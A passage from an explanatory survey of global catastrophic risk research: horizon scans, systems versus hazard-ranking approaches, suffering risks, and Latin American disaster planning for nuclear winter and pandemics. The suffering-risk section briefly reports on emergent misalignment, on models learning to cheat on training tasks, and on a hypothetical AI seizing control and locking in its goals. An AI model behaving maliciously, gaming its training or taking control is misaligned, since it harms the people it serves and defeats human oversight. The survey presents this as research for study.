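| 10 | Collisions between objects in orbit | Other |
| 11 | Loss of key trade hubs | Other |
| 12 | Political radicalisation after ecological damage | Climate |
| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | Climate |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without enough oversight | AI |
| 15 | Rapid warming if solar geoengineering suddenly stops | Climate |

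Although its authors work on four continents, the scan was led from Britain by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge, so it is not really a view from outside the core. Manifund's *Exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy* describes the Odyssean Institute's aim of combining expert judgement and computer models with citizens' assemblies.

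The result still differs considerably from Ord's list. AI comes first in both, but in the scan it is dangerous mostly because armies, governments and propagandists use it. An AI system that escapes human control and pursues its own aims is not among the 15. Weak states, which Ord did not treat as a separate risk, are second, and engineered pathogens are eighth.

The 30 authors were looking for neglected issues, and by 2024 whole institutes were working on loss of control over AI, so its absence from the scan doesn't mean they think Ord was wrong. A danger could be absent because the group thought it unimportant or because everyone already knew about it. The scan is therefore useful as a list of things to investigate, but not for deciding whether to fund work on heat stress or AI alignment.

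### Separate hazards or shared causes

In an essay for effective altruists, Nathaniel Cooke argues that their movement and the forecasters close to it overlook what disaster researchers and safety engineers have learned. Cooke recommends, among other ideas, Normal Accident Theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. A list of separate hazards will miss such accidents because no item looks dangerous enough on its own.

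Shared causes can also change what is worth doing. Suppose there are ten hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and weak government accounts for half of each risk. Eliminating one hazard removes about 1 percentage point of risk, while fixing government removes about 5. Suppose instead that one hazard carries a 10% risk, the other nine carry 0.1% each, and better government halves only those nine. Better government would then remove 0.45 points, while cutting the largest risk by a twentieth would remove 0.5. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether shared causes affect the largest hazard, which most people in the core think is AI.

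The core has paid some attention to shared causes. Ord calls them risk factors, and guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. With a total risk of 1 in 6, that is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the 0.1% that Ord assigned directly to nuclear war. Even by Ord's own estimates, then, a ranking of separate hazards can leave out much of the risk that shared causes contribute.

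One of the two main complaints about the systems approach from people who prefer to rank hazards is that it seldom shows how everyone would die. A food crisis or a failed state leaves survivors who could rebuild. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge reviewed the possible causes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) and found that most would leave some people alive somewhere. But he also thought that cascading failures of power and food supplies, and the chaos after them, might finally cause extinction. Collapse could lead to extinction, but nobody has worked out how in much detail.

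Critics also complain that the approach gives little help in setting priorities. Fourteen stresses and nine systems make 126 possible combinations. Researchers in Finland have catalogued 153 potential crises, and the World Academy of Art and Science's chart covers 37 reports and 11 books that disagree about which risks come first. A foundation could spread $10 million across all of these and change nothing. Defenders can reply that some measures, such as larger food reserves, help in many different crises, so funders don't have to guess which one will come.

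Ranking risks by probability gives funders an order of priority, but the probabilities are uncertain. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1%. Their estimates for catastrophes short of extinction were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%. Because the two groups still differed by a factor of six on extinction after months of argument, a ranking based on their figures may depend more on whom the organisers asked than on the actual risks.

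A Lancet commission has tried to combine the two approaches. It spent three years on threats to future health and presented its work in Berlin in October 2026, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). It singled out nuclear war and malicious use of AI as dangers that could end humanity by 2100 (Euronews, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says*, 2026). A government could use such a list to address the few extinction-level threats separately and look for shared causes among the rest.

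Better evidence could settle some of this disagreement. The Cascade Institute could publish its measurements of stress in each system and use them to predict which countries or markets the next big shock will hurt most. If those predictions beat forecasts based only on the size of the shock, the systems approach would deserve a larger share of the funding. A model showing a plausible path from several linked failures to human extinction would strengthen its case even more. If repeated attempts found no such path, and survivors recovered in every realistic version, that would favour the core's focus on a few hazards.

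It would help to know how much AI risk depends on politics. If a well-run government could reliably stop an unsafe model, then weak states and distrust between countries are among the main causes of AI risk, and people working on those problems are also working on AI safety. If nobody knows how to make such a model safe, good institutions could delay it, but someone would still have to solve the technical problem.

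## Suffering risks: a priority with German and Swiss origins

A few researchers, whose organisations grew up in Basel and Berlin, work on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. People who rank hazards and people who study connected systems mostly agree that the aim is for civilisation to survive, but these researchers worry more about what a surviving civilisation might do.

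### How an s-risk differs from extinction

If an engineered virus killed everyone within a year, the good lives that might have followed would never happen, but human suffering would end. That would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. S-risk researchers fear outcomes like one in which humanity spreads to other stars and most people live well, but the economy runs on conscious computer programs, some of which are in constant agony. By Bostrom's definition, that outcome might not be an existential catastrophe.

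A future can count as an s-risk even if someone who subtracts its suffering from its happiness would call it wonderful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings, to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, which in today's population would be less than one person, but 10^25 is about 85 trillion times the number of humans ever born.

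In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) distinguish three outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", the victims may be a small minority, but they suffer more than everyone in Earth's history combined. In a "net suffering outcome", mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept a period of net suffering if it led to much more happiness later, but would always want to avoid the pan-generational outcome. That outcome would probably also be an existential catastrophe, since it would ruin humanity's potential for good.

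### From Basel and Berlin to London

Much of the early thinking came from Brian Tomasik, who began posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering in 2006. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, the institute started in July 2013, and Tomasik left a job at Microsoft that autumn to concentrate on research. Volunteers did all the institute's work in its first year, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page.

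Support came from Swiss effective altruists. GBS Switzerland, the Basel branch of a German foundation, raised money for charities and campaigned for animals. The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, noticed that Swiss and Swedish effective altruists paid more attention to animals than English-speaking ones did. It credited the Swiss with briefly getting meat banned from a university cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles. This background probably helps explain the interest in s-risks, since people who already care about hens' suffering may find it easier to care about artificial minds that don't exist yet.

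GBS Switzerland passed its work to the Effective Altruism Foundation, also in Basel, in November 2015. In 2016 the foundation gave half of its unrestricted donations, about 439,000 Swiss francs, to the institute, which had spent about 72,000 francs in 2015. By 2017 the institute had a Berlin address.

The organisation handed over its work with local effective altruists in 2018 and later left the German-speaking world for London. It expected to find staff more easily there and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. In March 2020 it became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020). It kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with charity work or activism. The center has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021, and the Swiss foundation closed in 2025.

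The Center on Long-Term Risk still gets some of its funding from Switzerland, through the Basel non-profit Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic gave away around $30 million across all its causes in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, and was an early investor in Anthropic. The center is small. It lost its executive director and then a research director in 2025, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists eight summer research fellows. A second group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, also prioritizes suffering risks.

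### The moral premise

The argument for working on s-risks starts from suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special moral weight to preventing intense suffering. Some supporters would accept suffering in exchange for happiness, but only if the happiness were much greater. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Lukas Gloor has defended a third view, tranquilism, on which pleasure is good only because it frees us from craving and discomfort.

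For people who believe happiness can make up for suffering, the case for preventing extinction depends on how much happiness that takes. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares extinction prevention to buying lottery tickets, each of which is a possible future. If the average ticket contains 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, someone who needs ten units of happiness to make up for one of suffering should buy, while someone who needs 1,000 should not.

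Some well-known effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. The center agreed that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering, but thought this estimate far too confident. Its disagreement with the core is therefore partly about facts. Someone with ordinary values might be less keen on the lottery if the ratio were two to one.

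### How suffering could reach that scale

The future could also be very large. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies. Those numbers are based on digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether a computer program can suffer. If it can't, the most obvious remaining s-risks involve animals on other planets.

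DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts the possible causes into incidental, agential and natural.

An incidental s-risk is a risk of suffering as a side effect of people or machines pursuing some other goal. Factory farming is the usual precedent. Farmers use it because it produces meat cheaply, not because anyone wants animals to suffer. They killed about 10 billion land animals a year for meat around 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. A future civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution for research. If the simulated animals were conscious, they would feel hunger and fear, and sparing them these feelings would make the simulation less accurate.

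An agential s-risk involves someone, such as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology, causing suffering on purpose. A small mistake could also lead an AI system to do this. OpenAI once trained a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug reversed the goal and the model produced as much of that text as it could. With the same mistake, a very powerful AI meant to reduce suffering would try to maximize it. An AI that had never learned to care about suffering would be less likely to go wrong in this way, so an almost successful attempt to give an AI human values could end worse than a complete failure.

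Natural s-risks arise without anyone causing them. For example, wild animals may be starving or dying of disease on many planets, and a civilisation able to help might leave them alone, as people mostly do with wild animals on Earth. If humans had put the animals there, DiGiovanni would call this an incidental s-risk instead.

The effective altruist Ben West reads the same history more hopefully. He argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", so factory farming will end once growing meat from cells is cheaper. Sotala and Gloor take this argument seriously, but reply that efficiency could also favour suffering, for example if anxious digital workers were more productive than happy ones.

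### What researchers can do now

The last premise is that work today can change the odds. DiGiovanni thinks the best opportunities come before events that fix the future for a very long time. One such event would be an AI taking control and protecting its own goals from change. In that case, researchers would only have to influence how people build the AI, without predicting the next million years.

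One of the center's two lines of practical work concerns malicious "personas" in language models. The center helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to act maliciously in general. It then worked on inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model during training to behave badly, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and is less likely to pick it up as a general trait. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that the technique prevents the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

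The second line of research is about threats between AI systems. Suppose one AI cares about people, and a rival threatens to torture them unless it gets more computing power. The first AI could commit in advance to treat a threat against a worthless pile of sand exactly as it would a threat against people. The rival then gains just as much by threatening the sand, and if negotiations fail, it destroys only sand. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off. It works only if the rival believes the commitment and does not threaten both.

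In April 2026, the center published a research agenda on such arrangements, which it wants AI companies to make more likely. The work on personas has more evidence behind it because researchers can test it on existing models, while nobody has yet seen two superhuman AIs negotiate.

### Where this work helps survival and where it may not

Much of the work on suffering risks also helps secure humanity's survival, the core aim of existential-risk research. A war between great powers or a race to build AI could lead to extinction or to a long-lasting, cruel regime, so people who prioritize survival and those who prioritize reducing suffering both want to prevent them. Sotala and Gloor's first recommendation was general work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human aims.

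DiGiovanni later took a more cautious view. Better alignment makes it less likely that an indifferent AI takes over, but it could help a malevolent ruler control a powerful system, or turn complete failures into near misses. Even a well-aligned AI might spread life through space without doing much to prevent its suffering. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work, despite the core's enthusiasm for it, is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks.

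The two aims conflict most clearly over disaster shelters. Shelters raise the chance that somebody survives to rebuild civilisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in 2016 that the rebuilt civilisation might have worse values and fiercer arms races than ours, in which case shelters could make the future worse on average. It gave no evidence that this would happen, and survivors might just as well become more careful.

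### Why suffering should count for more

Classical utilitarians reject the moral premise because they consider a happy life as good as an equally intense miserable life is bad. On their view, preventing extinction could easily matter more than preventing an unlikely s-risk. Supporters of s-risk work reply that people needn't be sure of suffering-focused ethics to act on it. They argue that almost every moral view counts agony as bad, while views differ widely about what makes a future good, so someone unsure which view is right has reason to start by preventing agony.

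The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill instead sees moral uncertainty as a reason to prevent extinction, since a surviving humanity can think further and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that in most futures with s-risks, humane people have lost control, perhaps to an AI, so nobody could make those corrections. This is a good reply for AI takeover, but a weaker one for a careless civilisation that can still learn.

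Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, defends the priority without relying on utilitarianism. It seems right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast, despite the slightly higher risk to pedestrians, but it would be wrong to do so just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks that creating happy people may be a benefit of this second kind, since nobody is badly off for never having existed. Measures against extinction should therefore generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

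Taken strictly, that rule would forbid any measure that keeps humanity alive, including a vaccine against an engineered plague, because a surviving humanity could still cause an s-risk. The vaccine would also save billions of living people from a painful death, which is much more like the drive to hospital.

### Tiny or unknowable probabilities

In 2017 Sotala and Gloor considered s-risks about as probable as extinction, but gave no numerical estimate. DiGiovanni, who gives none either, acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely, because there is no direct evidence for them and hardly anyone wants more suffering.

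The center argued in its 2016 paper that many unlikely paths can add up. Ten independent paths with a 1% chance each would give almost a 10% chance that at least one happens. But if each had a 0.001% chance, the total would be about 0.01%, and nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Appealing to the size of the future doesn't solve this problem, because the same arithmetic could justify almost any project. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^25 miserable beings means an expected 10 trillion of them, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. Precedents such as factory farming are better evidence, because they show that people tolerate suffering on a huge scale when it keeps costs low and is easy to ignore.

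### Whether the view favours extinction

If no amount of happiness can outweigh agony, a quick and painless end to humanity might look better than any large future. Most people find this conclusion appalling. The Center on Long-Term Risk holds a milder view, that happiness cannot *easily* outweigh extreme suffering, and says it also respects other values. Extinction also might not prevent s-risks, because an AI that killed everyone could go on to create minds that suffer.

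The movement's main reply is its commitment to cooperation. In 2016 the center told people who share its priority to compromise with those who want humanity to have a long future in space, and to work on what could go wrong along the way. Its reasons are practical as well as moral. If one group lobbied against space travel while another lobbied for it, both could spend a lot of money and cancel each other out. They might do better to support space travel together, with rules to protect any minds it creates. The commitment makes the movement safer, but the theory still has a problem, because a strict believer who rejected cooperation could still prefer extinction.

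## Catastrophic risk as disaster management in Latin America and Spain

Latin American governments already employ thousands of people to deal with earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) wants these officials to plan for a few much larger dangers as well, including engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear winter. A government can prepare for such disasters without holding a view about the far future or the moral weight of suffering.

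### ORCG and its theory of change

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) started in February 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, Spanish for "global catastrophic risks", and was using its longer name by December. It first worked on food supplies after a sudden loss of sunlight, disease outbreaks in Latin America, and AI regulation in Spain. In nine months its staff wrote four reports and four academic papers (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, 2023). Some of them also worked at organizations closer to the center of the field. Jaime Sevilla worked at the research group Epoch and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Juan García Martínez, ORCG's director by 2024, worked for ALLFED.

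ORCG bases its theory of change on three premises. The first is that most catastrophes could start anywhere, so countries have to prevent them together. The second is that no country can protect all of humanity, so each must be ready to protect its own people. The third is that several Spanish-speaking countries could do much more about these risks than anyone has asked them to do.

The first premise fits pandemics best. Central and South America are among the regions where new infectious diseases are most likely to emerge, according to research that ORCG cites. The premise fits nuclear winter less well, since ORCG thinks such a disaster is unlikely to start in Latin America. But the second premise applies, because Guatemala can't prevent a war between nuclear powers and would have to feed its people afterwards.

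ORCG's main example for the third premise is Argentina and Uruguay, which might still be able to feed themselves after a nuclear war. Perfil's *Argentina sería uno de los países más seguros ante una catástrofe global* (August 2026) has since brought the idea to a wider public, reporting on a study that puts Argentina among the safest countries in a global catastrophe.

ORCG also argues that a new group can achieve more where few others work, because the easy opportunities are still available. That may be true, but a region can also have few groups because progress there is difficult. ORCG says ideas spread more easily among its 20 countries, with about 680 million people, because they share a language. However, the 20 include Brazil, where more than 200 million people speak Portuguese.

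The group expects to change policy in five steps. Its staff get a subject onto the government's agenda and then help officials understand it. The government writes the subject into laws or national plans, carries out those plans, and inspires other countries to copy them.

ORCG got furthest in Argentina, where it had studied how the country could feed itself during a nuclear winter. In a forum comment, JorgeTorresC said that the head of the national risk system was interested in the subject, and that people had downloaded the study 52 times. The official's interest mattered more than the number of readers. ORCG then wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes, which officials put into a working manual for Argentina's 2024–2030 disaster plan. The chapter isn't binding, so this falls short of the third step.

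In April 2025 ORCG had money for its AI projects but warned that everything else might stop unless it raised $55,000 within a month. It wanted to get sunlight loss into Brazil's risk register, train people in biosecurity in Mexico, and help Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica plan for new kinds of risk. As of December 2026, there is no clear sign that these projects went ahead or that the group formally closed.

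Guillem Bas's online profile still listed him as ORCG's AI policy lead in May 2026, though it may have been out of date. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* describes a two-year grant from October 2024 for AI Risk Explorer, the group's website on AI risk scenarios. ORCG's AI work therefore probably lasted longer than its disaster work.

### The disaster systems of 19 countries

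ORCG's most ambitious publication, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares how Brazil and 18 Spanish-speaking countries manage disasters. ORCG reissued it in 2024 with a prologue by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo.

In most of these countries, national, regional and local committees share disaster management under a law that sets out who does what. Civil defence services coordinate it in Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Argentina set up its present system in 2016 and Chile passed its first risk-management law in 2021, while Ecuador still had no such law when ORCG wrote. Costa Rica requires every municipality to have a strategy for reducing disaster risk. In Colombia, 82% of local governments had one, compared with 56% in Chile.

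Countries often build disaster-management systems after a catastrophe. Colombia did so after the Nevado del Ruiz volcano destroyed the town of Armero in 1985, and Honduras after Hurricane Mitch in 1998. ORCG cites the 2019 collapse of the Brumadinho dam as the equivalent event for Brazil, but Brazil's main civil-defence law dates from 2012, the year after floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro killed more than 900 people.

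The national plans mostly cover familiar hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis on the Pacific coast and hurricanes in the Caribbean. ORCG found very little in them about its three priorities. The five countries with the best scores for AI governance (Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru) had all left AI out of their disaster plans. Only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics, all briefly, even though Covid-19 had killed well over a million people in the region.

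No country, in Latin America or elsewhere, had a plan for an abrupt sunlight-reduction scenario, in which soot or dust from a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact dims the sun and cuts harvests. ORCG found that no government had published guidance on coping with the climatic effects of a nuclear war. Britain had plans for monitoring radiation and receiving refugees after such a war, but not for failed harvests.

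### How a hazard gets into a national plan

Costa Rica's disaster management system took on a new hazard, cyberattacks, in response to events in 2022. In April criminals broke into the finance ministry's computers and demanded a ransom, and attacks that year hit about 30 public institutions. The government declared a state of emergency in May. The declaration required the national emergency commission, which normally deals with events such as floods and earthquakes, to write a General Emergency Plan for Cyberattacks. Costa Rica then described cyber threats as a new problem in a UN review of the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk.

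Costa Rica could recover its computer systems after an attack and then prepare for the next one, but it would be too late to start planning for nuclear winter after it began. Once the sun had dimmed, officials would have only a few months to replace the coming harvests. The nearest precedent, the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, led to a food crisis the following year. Even that eruption predates the country's own records, since Costa Rica became independent in 1821.

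Methods that rely on past losses also tend to leave out rare disasters for a mathematical reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 of Costa Rica's roughly five million people. The expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year, far more than floods and earthquakes normally cause there. A UN assessment of the region used 38 years of losses. The chance that a record of this length contains no such catastrophe is

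(199/200)^38 ≈ 0.83

So officials who averaged past deaths would almost never get close to the right answer. They would put the expected loss at zero 83% of the time. If the catastrophe had happened once in those 38 years, they would estimate about 13,000 deaths a year, five times the correct figure.

The period a plan covers also matters. Costa Rica's national plan ran from 2021 to 2025, and the chance of this catastrophe is only about 2.5% in any five years but 39% over a century. An official could reasonably leave the risk out of every five-year plan, and the country would then never prepare for it.

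ORCG also names three biases that have the same effect. People concentrate on familiar threats, threats inside their own borders and the near future. It found that governments seldom explain how they choose which hazards to assess. It wants them to publish their methods, including the time horizon and how much they discount future losses, and to use forecasts and scenarios where they have no record of past events.

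The OECD has developed methods of this kind. Its *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* has seven steps, in which officials identify and assess new risks, share information, judge how well they manage these risks, and run exercises to find gaps. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes a method in which officials imagine several possible futures instead of predicting one.

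These methods would put nuclear winter on the list but not settle how high it should rank. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could not agree on the estimates needed for a ranking, and a Costa Rican committee is unlikely to do better. But it could use a range of estimates and check whether a cheap preparation is worthwhile even at the low end.

### What ORCG recommends

ORCG wants every country to have a national AI plan, AI regulations, and one institution mainly responsible for governing AI. That institution would send its risk assessments to the disaster-management system. Governments would start by checking AI in public services. If a health service used AI to shorten waiting lists, for example, officials would test whether the system discriminated against some patients. If an electricity company used AI to run the grid, they would test whether the system could withstand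 a cyberattack. Regulators could also order companies to fix or withdraw unsafe products.

These measures mostly address harm from AI systems already in use. The report also mentions systems that might cause catastrophes on their own, but a country that buys its AI from companies in California has little control over how they train it. To address this, ORCG mainly recommends taking part in international negotiations.

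The recommendations on biological risks suit the region better. ORCG proposes that doctors and vets share data on outbreaks, since many new diseases come from animals. It recommends that governments regulate high-containment laboratories, hold exercises for accidental and deliberate releases of pathogens, and restrict antibiotics on farms. It also urges them to act against deforestation and the illegal wildlife trade, which bring people into contact with animals that carry unfamiliar viruses.

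ORCG suggests dealing with a loss of sunlight by rationing food, giving people the crops that now go to animals and biofuel, and agreeing with neighbours to keep trade open. If each country hoarded its own food, some would have far too little. ORCG's recommendation of minimum prices for staple foods to protect farmers looks out of place, because prices in a famine would be far above any likely minimum.

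ORCG recommends that each ministry manage the catastrophic risks in its own field, that the national disaster agency supervise the ministries, and that an independent commission audit the results. Separating these roles is sensible because an agency that audits its own work has little reason to report that a plan was never put into practice.

### The biosafety survey

In 2024 ORCG surveyed professionals in nine countries about biosafety, biosecurity and public health. The respondents prioritised training programmes and stronger regulation, and their main problems were a lack of money, government support and continuing training.

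ORCG's summary of the survey gives no sample size or percentages, so readers can't tell how far training came ahead of other needs, or whether one large country supplied most of the answers. Laboratory workers also have an interest in more money for training. Their support for regulation is more persuasive, because many of the new rules would apply to their own work.

It also agrees with ORCG's earlier map of the region's laboratories. Brazil and Argentina had three at biosafety level 4, the highest level, used for the most dangerous pathogens. The region had another four at level 3+ and 37 at level 3, but no standard rules for them and no consistent way of collecting data. An accident at any of these could affect people well beyond Latin America, so this is probably ORCG's strongest case that the region can reduce a global risk at its source.

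### Latin America and AI governance

ORCG argues that Latin America could become important for governing AI because the region has technical talent and a strong diplomatic tradition, might attract companies that supply computing power, and could pass effective regulation, and because AI could seriously harm its societies.

The evidence is strongest for the diplomatic tradition. In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first large populated region to ban nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the 1990s, which is useful experience for anyone designing an AI treaty. In February 2023 governments in the region signed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. ORCG writes in its main report that every government in the region signed, but in its theory of change it lists Nicaragua, Grenada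 and Dominica as exceptions.

Advanced AI differs from these precedents because Latin American countries cannot limit the most capable models just by keeping their own promises. No country in the region had nuclear weapons to give up in 1967, and none has a leading AI company today. The region can still propose rules and contribute votes at the UN.

Data centres might give Latin American governments more direct influence. Uruguay attracted investment from Google and Microsoft in 2023. A government that hosts enough chips can demand to know what companies use them for, but a company that disliked the rules could build its next data centre in another country.

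### Other groups in the region

Several other institutions in Latin America work on parts of the problem, though few would call it existential risk. In Brazil, Robert Muggah and Ilona Szabó of the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, have written about the inequality and political instability that AI could cause. In Mexico, the national university UNAM held a colloquium on global catastrophic risks with ORCG and worked with it on a book. The Mexican biosafety association, AMEXBIO, also worked with ORCG.

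Chile and Uruguay have parliamentary commissions that study the future. Chile's has worked on AI, climate change and "neurorights", which protect people's brain data from misuse. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity. Uruguay's commission hosted a world summit of such bodies in 2023, where members discussed AI. In Colombia and Argentina, national disaster plans already cover some technological accidents, such as explosions and data leaks, so they are an obvious place to add AI.

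RiesgosIA.org, a site with an Argentine contact number, opened in February 2026 to explain AI risks in Spanish and English. It has a map of 118 risks, a job board and a career guide. Barchart's *New Periodic Table of AI Risks Organizes 118 Artificial Intelligence Threats*, a press release, reports more than 6,000 visits from 56 countries. That is small for a language with about 500 million native speakers, but the site could still help the few people who want to work in the field.

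### Gaps in the report

An early critic found ORCG's definition of a global catastrophic risk too broad, because it covers anything that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide, which might include the 2008 financial crisis. The critic also wanted ORCG's report to include much more about the region's geography and economy. Brazil and Mexico have over half of Latin America's people and about three quarters of its economic output, but they get little attention in the report, and its appendix of national initiatives leaves out Brazil. ORCG also doesn't assess how much money each government could spend on preparation.

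The critic was particularly doubtful about insurance. ORCG proposes an insurance programme, backed by reinsurance, for threats to the well-being of most of humanity. Ordinary disaster insurance works because the policyholders rarely all suffer at once. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, for example, have a joint scheme for earthquakes, and an earthquake in Chile doesn't usually damage Mexico. In a nuclear winter, nearly everyone would claim together, and even if the insurers stayed solvent, their payouts couldn't buy grain that hadn't been harvested. Insurance could help with a regional flood or a small epidemic, but for the largest disasters governments would need food and equipment instead.

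ORCG also missed a historical example that would have strengthened its case considerably. It mentions Tambora, which probably killed fewer than 250,000 people, but not the famines linked to the El Niño of 1876–79, a warming of the Pacific that disrupted rainfall across the tropics. Those famines killed an estimated 30 to 50 million people worldwide, including perhaps half a million in north-eastern Brazil. A Brazilian official who looked back 150 years instead of a few decades would find a global food disaster that reached Brazil without any loss of sunlight.

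### Whether poorer countries can afford to prepare

A more basic objection is that countries with frequent floods and widespread poverty have better uses for their money. Disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, according to UN figures that ORCG cites. A mayor who spends the drainage budget on planning for nuclear winter may have to justify that choice if the city floods. ORCG replies that preventing disasters saves four to seven dollars for every dollar spent, but that estimate is for disaster prevention in general and is weak evidence about very rare events.

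A funder in the core might object for almost the opposite reason. On *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, the group's fundraising page on Manifund, one commenter found its projects reasonable but doubted that they tackled the most important bottlenecks in AI and biology, and thought that training junior staff might do more good. To satisfy both critics, ORCG would need projects that help with ordinary emergencies and also make a noticeable difference in a global one.

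Its best reply, which defenders of the systems approach also give, is that many preparations do both, because different hazards often have the same consequences, such as broken supply chains. Cremades similarly says of the 2026 horizon scan that the loss of trade hubs, extreme heat, nuclear winter and ocean changes would all damage the food system, and that weak institutions make every other risk worse.

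A grain reserve illustrates this argument and its limits. An adult can live on roughly 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so a country of five million people would need about 270,000 tonnes for 90 days. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $68 million, or $14 per person, excluding storage. The reserve would be useful after a hurricane, a drought or an export ban like those of 2022. In a nuclear winter it would run out long before harvests recovered, but it would give the government three months to ration food and change what farmers grow.

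But most of the benefit for ordinary disasters comes from the first few weeks of supplies. A government that stores another two months' worth is paying mainly to prepare for rarer events, and must decide whether they justify the cost. Disease surveillance is easier to justify, because a laboratory that tests for dengue every week can also look for an unfamiliar virus at little extra cost. ORCG's proposal to turn wood and crop waste into sugar is harder to justify to a finance minister, since it would help people very little after a flood.

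## Feeding people when sunlight is cut

Harvests might take a decade to recover after a large nuclear war. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies what people could eat once their grain reserves ran out. Its researchers think the world could plausibly produce enough food even in the most severe nuclear winter that modellers usually simulate, as long as countries kept trading and almost immediately changed what they grew.

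### From burning cities to failed harvests

In an abrupt sunlight-reduction scenario caused by nuclear war, soot from burning cities dims the sun. The heat from a nuclear explosion can set buildings alight kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air carries the smoke upwards.

The damage to the climate depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most soot out within weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometres up, there is no rain and the air mixes slowly, so soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which warms the air around them and lifts them higher.

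Large volcanic eruptions dim the sun with droplets of sulphuric acid, and asteroid impacts dim it with dust and soot. In *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues (2024) cite yearly chances of about 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet, 0.01% for a supervolcano and 1% for nuclear war. The figure for war is the least certain. It implies a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century, and such a war might not burn enough cities to cause a nuclear winter.

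With less sunlight, the land cools within weeks and rainfall drops. For the usual worst case of 150 million tonnes of soot, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (2023) gives a fall in temperature of 7 to 15°C, with 15 to 80% less sunlight and 20 to 70% less rain. At the height of the last ice age, the world was only about 5°C cooler than it is now. Parts of the northern hemisphere would have frost in summer, which kills maize and soybeans.

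Governments would then probably ban food exports, as more than 20 did in the much milder crisis of 2022. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues used a network model of the grain trade to trace how such a shock would spread, and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100% of their food imports. The world's food stocks would last for several months, but the cold would be worst two to three years after the war.

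### How many people could starve

The most widely cited death estimates come from a 2022 study led from Rutgers University in New Jersey, which combined climate, crop and fishery models. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
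|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
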